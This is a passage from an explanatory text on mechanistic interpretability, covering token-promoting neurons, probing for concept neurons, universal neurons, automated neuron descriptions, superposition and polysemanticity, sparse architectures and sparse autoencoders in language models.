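A layer multiplies each neuron's output weights by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the list of numbers for the current position. At the end of the network, the model scores each token by taking the dot product of that list with the token's direction. A neuron whose output weights point in the direction for "an" therefore tends to raise the score of "an" when its activation is positive.

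GPT-2 Large has a neuron for the word "an", one of about 184,000 neurons in the model. Researchers found it in 2023 while studying how the model predicts "a" or "an", which depends on a word it has not yet produced. They wrote a short text in which someone picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something, and stopped the text before "a" or "an". The model gave "an" a 64 percent chance of coming next. When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, "a" became more likely than "an".

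They then ran the lemon version again, but replaced one neuron's activation with its value from the apple version. For one neuron near the end of the network, this restored 50 percent of the original difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Replacing that entire layer's activations restored 49 percent, so the one neuron accounted for essentially all of the layer's effect.

This experiment used only one pair of texts, but the neuron behaved similarly on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more strongly it fired, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. The model is not very good at predicting "an", which occurred 12,000 times in the text but was the top prediction only 1,500 times. Several other neurons also have output weights that favour "an", so this neuron is probably not the only one that contributes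 to the prediction.

Neurons this clear are hard to find by choosing a word and searching for its neuron. The same researchers searched for a neuron for "though" and found one that also promotes "however". They had more success searching for pairs of a neuron and a token where the neuron favours that token far more than any other, and no other neuron favours the token as much. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation was strongly linked to the model's prediction.

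Similar neurons appear in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. In one of its later layers, 4 of the first 20 neurons each have output weights that clearly favour variants of one word or fragment: "coming", "St", "det" and "for". For most of the others, the best-matching tokens have nothing obvious in common. Neurons with strong matches are more common in the later layers, as one would expect if they help to choose the next token. This evidence comes only from the weights, so it doesn't show how much any of these neurons changes a prediction.

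Many promoting neurons raise the probability of a set of tokens rather than one. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes late-layer neurons that do this for groups such as second-person pronouns or single digits. Other neurons lower the probability of a group, including one that makes the model less likely to predict any number between 1700 and 2050, which covers most of the years people write about. The neurons that lower probabilities are typically in later layers than those that raise them.

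Neurons in newer models can be harder to interpret. In GPT-2 and OPT, a neuron computes one weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. Many current models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums. They apply a function called Swish to the first sum, the gate, and multiply the result by the second. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative ones. If the second sum is −2, a gate of 3 gives an activation of about −5.7, and a gate of −1 gives about +0.5.

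Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights point in the direction for "again", so a positive activation promotes "again" and a negative one suppresses it. On 68 percent of tokens, the gate was positive and the second sum was negative, so their product, the activation, was negative. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

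Both sums were negative on 17 percent of tokens. In the strongest of these cases, "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". These activations stay small because Swish never goes below about −0.28. Much larger positive activations can occur when both sums are positive, but those cases had no obvious pattern. Looking only at the neuron's strongest activations would therefore miss the ones that show what it does.

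### Phrases and contexts

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, chose features first, then searched language models for neurons that represent them. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best detects the feature.

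Some of the features were compound words, such as "social security", which a model receives as two tokens but which means something different from its parts. The researchers probed for 21 of these and found many neurons that seemed to detect them almost perfectly. A neuron would fire on "social security" but not on "social" or "security" in other pairs. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

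No single neuron was enough to identify "social security", but three together were. Each also fires on many other phrases, but these mostly differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the test. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Phrases suit superposition well because only one of the billions of possible token pairs can end at any given position, so two pairs are never present at once to interfere with each other.

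The weights suggest that superposition is most common in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This and the OPT study's finding of dedicated token detectors in early layers can both hold, because even in the largest OPT model the detectors are less than half a percent of the neurons in the first half of the network, which leaves plenty of others to share phrases. The two model families also use different activation functions. OPT's sets negative values to exactly zero, which could make its neurons more selective.

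In the middle layers, the probes found neurons that seem to be dedicated to a single feature. These respond to a kind of text rather than a single word. One fires on French, another on patent documents, and another on code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go, so such neurons may help to tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous token.

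Ablating one of these neurons made the model worse at predicting text of that kind and barely changed its predictions on other text. Ablating one neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8 percent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest, which has about 524,000. The neuron in the larger model may be just as specific to French, but the model relies on it much less.

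Some context neurons are outside the middle layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that depend on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English.

It is hard to be sure that any of these neurons has only one meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons do not fire in comments. A neuron that seemed to represent hockey players responded more generally to Canada. Another identified the titles of research papers with an accuracy score above 0.95 out of 1, but titles made up less than half of its activations in the full text. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

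A probe may need several neurons because its feature combines other features, so needing several is not proof of superposition either. If a model had one neuron each for living people, women and soccer players, a probe for living female soccer players would need all three.

Larger models were more likely to have a single neuron for some features, such as programming languages and facts about people. Size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. Some features may become harder to find in one neuron as models grow. A small model might have a neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe that uses one neuron to detect capital letters would then do worse on the large model, even though the large model's neurons are more specific.

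### Neurons that recur across training runs

Probes can find only the features that researchers think of testing. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) started from the neurons instead. They compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They reasoned that a neuron is more likely to represent something meaningful if a neuron in another model fires on the same text.

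"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" measured the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons from two different models over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, it replaced the second model's neurons with random directions in the same layer. A neuron counted as universal if its highest correlation with a neuron exceeded its highest correlation with a random direction by more than 0.5, on average over the other four models. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) met this threshold, as did about 4 percent in GPT-2 Small.

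Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation, but usually not as a word. One group of neurons fires on a particular letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. One neuron fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. Some depend only on the current token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues also found position-dependent neurons in OPT. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fire in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover all 2,048 positions.

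In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 percent a quarter of the way through to 5.7 percent three quarters of the way through. Over 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last stage, it was 11.3 percent with a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 2.4 percent with a threshold of 0.6.

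Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially. Setting all the others to zero changed them very little, even though the others outnumber the universal neurons by about 16 to 1. Much of the effect came from the first layer, so universal neurons may not be equally important throughout the network. Still, a small minority of neurons seems to be consistent and important.

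These percentages don't measure how many neurons stand for one concept. Two training runs could divide the same words among neurons differently, so a neuron that stands for a single concept in one run could have no match in the other.

### Descriptions of every neuron

Researchers have also tried to describe every neuron in a model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) reports OpenAI's survey of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and write a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1.

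OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Some of the low scores reflect poor descriptions rather than confusing neurons, since people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

A high score is also weak evidence that a neuron's description is right. Huang and colleagues, who counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, point out that each score is based on ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have only a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the mistake.

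This helps explain why these descriptions did so badly when Huang and colleagues compared them with what the neurons fired on. The descriptions averaged 0.56 out of 1 on a measure that combines both kinds of error. Every neuron in the test had a score of at least 0.8 from GPT-4, but higher scores did not go with better results.

Combining neurons helped, but the choice of neurons mattered less as more were combined. A weighted combination of 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached 0.73, while a combination of 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Information about these concepts is apparently spread so widely that almost any group of neurons contains some of it.

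The descriptions also predicted causal effects poorly. Huang and colleagues chose groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned a concept, such as verbs or places, and transplanted their activations from one sentence to another. In most tasks, this changed the model's answers about as often as transplanting the activations of randomly chosen neurons. Only the neurons described as representing numbers did better than chance.

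Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test sentences had much more effect. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the layer's effect, but in GPT-2 XL that is 1,280 neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. The "an" neuron comes closest to a counterexample, but it promotes a word in the output, whereas most of the descriptions in this test described what a neuron detects in the input.

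In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) later described all 458,752 neurons in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, for about $21,000. These neurons are gated and can have negative activations, so the researchers produced two descriptions of each, one for each sign. The two can be related. For example, one neuron has strong positive activations on mentions of the east, such as the East Coast, and strong negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest.

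On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The average in OpenAI's survey was only 0.15, but the difference does not show that Llama's neurons are clearer than GPT-2's, because the methods differed. Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and kept the best, and they trained a model specifically to predict activations from such descriptions. When they used an ordinary language model instead, as OpenAI had, the average fell to 0.38.

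Some of Llama's neurons respond to strings of letters rather than to words or meanings. One neuron's best description, which scored 0.86, was a list of fragments containing "ab" or something similar, such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". Other neurons are less specific than their descriptions. For example, those that the survey associates with the Bible also fire on unrelated text. The scores would largely fail to reflect this, because 20 of the 25 passages used for each score are those that activate the neuron most strongly.

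## Why do some neurons match one concept when most do not?

Training rewards a network for correct outputs, whether or not people can interpret its neurons. When Bau and colleagues replaced an image network's neurons with random directions, 80 percent fewer concepts had a detector. Something in the design or training of networks must therefore make neurons more likely than other directions to match concepts.

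### The pull towards single neurons

The activation function is the most likely reason that some neurons match one concept. It acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a privileged basis, a set of axes that differ from other directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must pass on two features, "dog" with strength x and "car" with strength y. The obvious design sends x to one neuron and y to the other. Another design rotates both axes by 45 degrees, so the first neuron receives (x + y)/√2 and the second receives (x − y)/√2.

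Without an activation function, the two designs would be equally good, because the next layer could undo the rotation. Adding the two rotated values and dividing by √2 gives x, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives y. But a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which destroys the information in them.

| Input | Activations, one feature per neuron | Activations, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (x = 1, y = 0) | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
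| Car (x = 0, y = 1) | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0 |
| Dog and car (x = 1, y = 1) | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Very clear car (x = 0, y = 2) | 0, 2 | 1.41, 0 |

The rotated neurons have the same activations for a dog with a car as for a very clear car, so later layers cannot distinguish the two. If the task depends on the difference, training favors aligning the features with the neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a privileged basis as making such alignment plausible, not certain.

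If the activation function is the cause, moving the axes along which it acts should move the features too. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested this on small networks that compress images and then rebuild them. Their activation functions act along directions Bird chose instead of along the neurons. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neurons, though much more around some of those directions than others. Before training, they hardly clustered around any of them. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because activations can cluster around a direction that has no single meaning.

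Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a related result about pairs of networks in *Contravariance Theory*. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and rotating or stretching the layer can't remove it. Suppose that, in each of two successive layers, a fixed linear map (plus constants) converts the inputs of one network's neurons into the inputs of the other's. Then every neuron whose kink affects the next layer must have a partner in the other network that differs only in scale. If a task requires at least 60 such neurons and the layer has 100, at least 60 percent of the layer's neurons have partners.

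Neurons that match across two networks need not stand for a single concept, because both networks could have a neuron that responds to cats and cars. Real networks also probably meet the theorem's conditions only loosely. When Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models from different training runs, only a few percent of the neurons had a close match.

### Why the pull is missing between layers

A transformer's residual stream is a running sum passed from block to block, with d numbers for each token. Each block reads the stream through one grid of weights and adds its result through another, and no activation function acts on the stream's numbers one at a time. The stream is therefore like the two-neuron layer without its ReLU. Rotating the stream, and adjusting every grid that reads from it or adds to it to match, leaves the transformer's function unchanged. *ARO* (2026) describes this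 symmetry for transformers that use a common form of normalization, which rescales the whole list by its overall size.

After training, the stream's axes seem largely arbitrary, so a single number in the stream is a poor place to look for a concept. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared transformers of up to 70 million parameters from separate training runs and found that their streams differed by an essentially random rotation. After fitting one rotation to a single batch of activations, McCann could transfer feature directions from one model to another without retraining.

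In large transformers, however, a few of the numbers in the residual stream are up to 20 times as large as any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the reason in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 numbers in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those numbers had extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, they would spread over all 1,280 numbers and no number would stand out.

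Experiments ruled out normalization as the cause, because the extreme values remained when it was replaced with a version that treats all directions alike. They also ruled out rounding errors, since rotating a trained model's stream barely changed its predictions. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which sets a separate step size for each parameter and so treats the axes in which the computer stores the weights as special.

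*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) provides more direct evidence about Adam. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside their attention steps. Under plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, the two stayed equivalent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weights that determine which tokens attend to which were 56 percent apart. So a training algorithm can favour some axes even where the network's design does not, though neither study shows that those axes match concepts.

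### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Even in a layer with an activation function, training may only weakly favour giving each concept its own neuron. In the rotated layer from the example, the next layer could compute the dog's strength as √2 × (second neuron) and the car's as √2 × (first neuron − second neuron). Both results are correct whenever only one of the two is present. If dogs and cars appear together in one picture in 10,000, the errors in that picture have little effect on training. The first neuron then still responds to both dogs and cars, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each its own.

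A neuron can respond to several concepts because the network's features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, describes this in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The difference matters in practice because a rotation would give each of these features its own axis, which is impossible when there are more features than neurons, as in superposition.

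Features can fail to line up with neurons because the computation itself mixes them. A simple way to multiply two numbers with ReLU neurons is to approximate

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For x = 3 and y = 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. Some of the neurons respond to x + y, so a researcher who varied one input at a time would see them fire when either input is large. These neurons would look polysemantic, though one could also argue that x + y is the natural feature.

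A second possibility is that the network doesn't represent features as directions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same number. If meaning depended only on direction, the classification should not have changed, but the network classified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah. Their explanation is that scaling pushes some later neurons across their thresholds, and each combination of active and inactive neurons gives the network a different linear function. The same neuron could then have different meanings in different combinations.

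Chan expects such effects to be real but limited, because methods that treat features as directions work well in practice. The scaling experiment's results may also not apply to transformers, which rescale their activations before each step.

Finally, a network could memorize its inputs with something like a binary code, in which only the whole pattern of activations has meaning. The known constructions of this kind need extremely precise weights, so training probably doesn't produce them in that form.

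Some neurons may also look polysemantic because one word can have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may differ in meaning but share a word. For example, a neuron that fires on every "bat" would respond to text about both cricket and the animal, even though it matches a single word.

### Sharing by accident

Neurons can also end up shared by several features because of how training starts. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce its input, as in the toy model of superposition, but gave it at least as many neurons as features. Each input contained only one feature. They added a penalty on the total size of the activations, which encourages the network to use few neurons at a time.

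Every feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature has only one neuron left, usually the one that started with the largest weight for that feature.

Two features may by chance have their largest weight on the same neuron. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them is no longer represented by that neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU on the output removes the interference, so the neuron continues to represent both features.

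With n features and m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron and an even chance of having opposite signs. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/(4m).

With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives an expected 64 shared neurons, a quarter of the total. With 4,096 neurons and the same number of features, the expected number is still four. The trained networks matched this formula well. For 10,000 features, the expected number would fall to one only at about 25 million neurons.

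This is a counterexample to the idea that polysemantic neurons must come from a shortage of neurons, but it probably doesn't explain most polysemantic neurons in large networks. With four times as many neurons as features, the formula gives only 16 shared neurons out of 1,024 (under 2 percent), and no neuron in this model keeps more than two features.

The result may also depend on the artificial data. A reader of the original post predicted that features would largely stop sharing neurons if they sometimes appeared together, since two features with opposite signs would then cancel out. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features rarely appear together in practice, but agreed that the question needed testing. Their later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the activations can also lead to accidental sharing, so the penalty is not essential.

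How to fix a shared neuron depends on why it is shared. Adding neurons reduces accidental sharing only slowly, but Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and resuming training, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature. A list of what activates a neuron isn't enough to identify the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, counts a case as superposition only if the features' directions are also not at right angles and a stated method can recover the features. A researcher who recovers more features from a layer than it has neurons has shown something stronger, that the features could not each have their own neuron.

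### An activation function that favours single neurons

If the activation function encourages features to align with single neurons, a different function might strengthen that tendency. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. The new function converts the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, giving large values much larger shares, and multiplies each value by its share. Values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 stay almost the same, while values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 each shrink to a quarter. The function therefore weakens a feature spread over several neurons much more than a feature on one neuron.

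On its own, this change made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalization step after the new function restored almost all of the lost performance in models with up to 50 billion parameters.

To see whether the neurons were easier to interpret, the researchers looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading the passages that activated it most, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

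| Model size | Interpretable neurons, usual function | Interpretable neurons, new function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

Each pair of models had the same number of neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the difference. Some of the clearer neurons nearly stood for single words. Three fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none fired on the English word.

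But the normalization step may have let the network keep features that the new function was supposed to discourage. When all of a layer's activations are small because a feature is spread thinly across neurons, normalization makes them large again. To check this, one researcher sorted about a thousand passages that activated a neuron for "left" and "right". After normalization, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the idea that shared features remained in small activations.

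Elhage and colleagues took the loss of performance, and its recovery once concepts could share neurons again, as circumstantial evidence that superposition helps the network. They later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability, because a neuron that is easy to interpret when strongly active may not be when weakly active. The experiment therefore shows that a network's design affects its neurons' strongest activations, but it does not show that each new neuron stands for one concept.

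### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025; presented at ICML 2026). They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every grid and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

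They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (set of connected parts) that could still do the task with every other part ablated. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error.

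The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron fires on both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Removing only the few parts of a circuit severely damaged performance, so the network relies on them.

Some parts of this circuit had a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not. The researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail because those circuits looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other things, though less than in ordinary models.

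The method makes models less capable. With the total number of parameters fixed, removing more connections made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. More neurons therefore helped, but in a design where each added neuron left fewer connections for the others. In ordinary transformers, a wider layer gives every neuron more connections.

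Gao and colleagues could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so companies are unlikely to train their best models this way. The researchers instead hope to build an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, and use it as a guide to what ordinary models contain.

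*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later looked at individual connections and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers had an understandable role of their own, far more than in an ordinary model.

### Mixtures of experts

Many of the largest language models already use a different kind of sparsity to reduce cost. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A neuron in an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to that expert.

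Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether neurons match single concepts more closely in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones. They trained probes on 12 models to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, from a limited number of neurons. Probes given only one neuron were often nearly perfect on mixture-of-experts models but did much worse on ordinary models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons.

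Models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token had neurons that more clearly matched single concepts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, had clearer neurons than comparable ordinary models but less clear ones than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent.

The test favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and any expert, so a model with many experts per layer had many more chances of a good result. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. The router may already have filtered out much of the text that would wrongly activate a neuron, so some of the neuron's apparent success at detecting the concept may be due to the router.

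*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) takes the idea further with a router designed to prefer experts whose activations are easier to interpret.

The neurons of OLMoE-1B-7B were clearer than those of OLMo-7B, which a count of parameters would not have predicted. Both models come from the same family and have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of them for each token, while OLMo-7B uses them all. A count of neurons might not have predicted the difference either, since Bau and colleagues found that widening a layer beyond 768 neurons brought almost no new concept detectors. Predicting how many neurons match one concept would also require knowing how the network was trained, how many connections each neuron has and how much of the input reaches it.

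## Do learned directions match concepts better than neurons do?

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks whose neurons each had one meaning, but gave up. They explain the failure with an example of a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. Four features are equally common, only one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's word correctly but otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its prediction between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. So the researchers left the network as it was and trained a second one to find directions that match single concepts.

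### How a sparse autoencoder works

This second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has a long list of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons, and it processes each input in two steps. First it computes how strongly each direction is present in the layer's activations x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a constant. Then it tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b:

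x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the directions in use, which pushes the SAE to build each copy from only a few of them. The researcher chooses λ, the weight on the penalty. Researchers call the directions features, but the original network may not use all of them.

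In an invented example, a layer has two polysemantic neurons. Neuron 1 fires for dogs and cars, and neuron 2 fires for violins and cars. An SAE can represent their activity with three features, whose directions are (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for violins and (1, 1) for cars. The dog feature computes ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2), the violin feature computes ReLU(neuron 2 − neuron 1), and the car feature computes ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1).

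| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog feature | Violin feature | Car feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two directions would have been enough to reproduce the activations, since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). But describing a car that way takes two features with a total strength of 2, while a separate car feature needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, the length of (1, 1), so the penalty favors adding the third feature.

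The penalty can also give misleading results. A dog next to a violin gives the same activations as a car, so the SAE's car feature would activate. If the pictures contained no cars but many dogs with violins, the SAE would learn the same third direction, but it would stand for a dog with a violin.

### Comparing features with neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on their one-layer model's 512 neurons. In the SAE they studied most closely, 460 of the 4,096 features never or almost never fired, which leaves about seven working features per neuron.

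One of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The scores are the judgement of one person, who helped write the paper, but the gap is very large.

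Automated tests also favored features over neurons, but by a smaller margin. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, describe each feature or neuron. Claude then used the description to pick out the tokens that the feature or neuron promotes from an equal mix of promoted and random tokens. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

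An SAE's features might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. So the richer features found in the original model depend on what it learned in training.

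A single layer of 512 neurons is a very small test. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream contains the summed output of all earlier layers, so a feature found there could be a copy of an earlier neuron.

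The features rarely matched single neurons closely. For 82 percent of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Even a correlation of 0.3 is weak, because the neuron would account for only 9 percent of the variation in the feature. The researchers also looked at the best-matching neurons for some of the features and saw almost no resemblance in meaning.

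They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons by having a larger Claude model write a description of each and predict its activations from that description. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable. The larger model also rated, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated each feature or neuron matched its description. By this measure, features were significantly more specific than neurons in the previous layer.

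One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks. It also activates on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects the model's output, although the activation was far outside its normal range.

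Sensitivity, or how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, is harder to establish. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure it. As a basic check, they tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active feature in each language.

SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, but they aren't better for every purpose. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of SAE features.

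Many features also don't stand for a word. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked at the ten tokens that each feature promotes most in Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested whether these tokens are similar in spelling, whether they are similar in meaning, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features passed all three tests. This share depends on the thresholds, which they set so that half the features in one layer would pass each test. A feature for sarcasm would probably fail, because no small group of similar tokens expresses it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the model is about to choose a token, more than half of the features passed.

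### Using features to count concepts

If each feature is a concept, we could count the concepts a network represents by counting an SAE's features. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Features in the SAE | Share that never fired in 10 million tokens | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
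| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, so they were sparse, as superposition requires.

Even the largest SAE lacked features for some things the model knows. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To find a feature for each borough, the researchers gave the model the borough's name, took the five most active features, and had a person judge from their machine-written descriptions whether any was specifically about that borough. They found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They think it quite likely that the model has orders of magnitude more features than their SAEs found. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which reports an SAE with 16 million features, suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

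Templeton and colleagues then tested what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common names almost always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature if it was mentioned slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of working features. The SAE with 12 million working features therefore had about an even chance of including a concept mentioned once in 12 million tokens. An SAE would need about a billion working features to have the same chance of including a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

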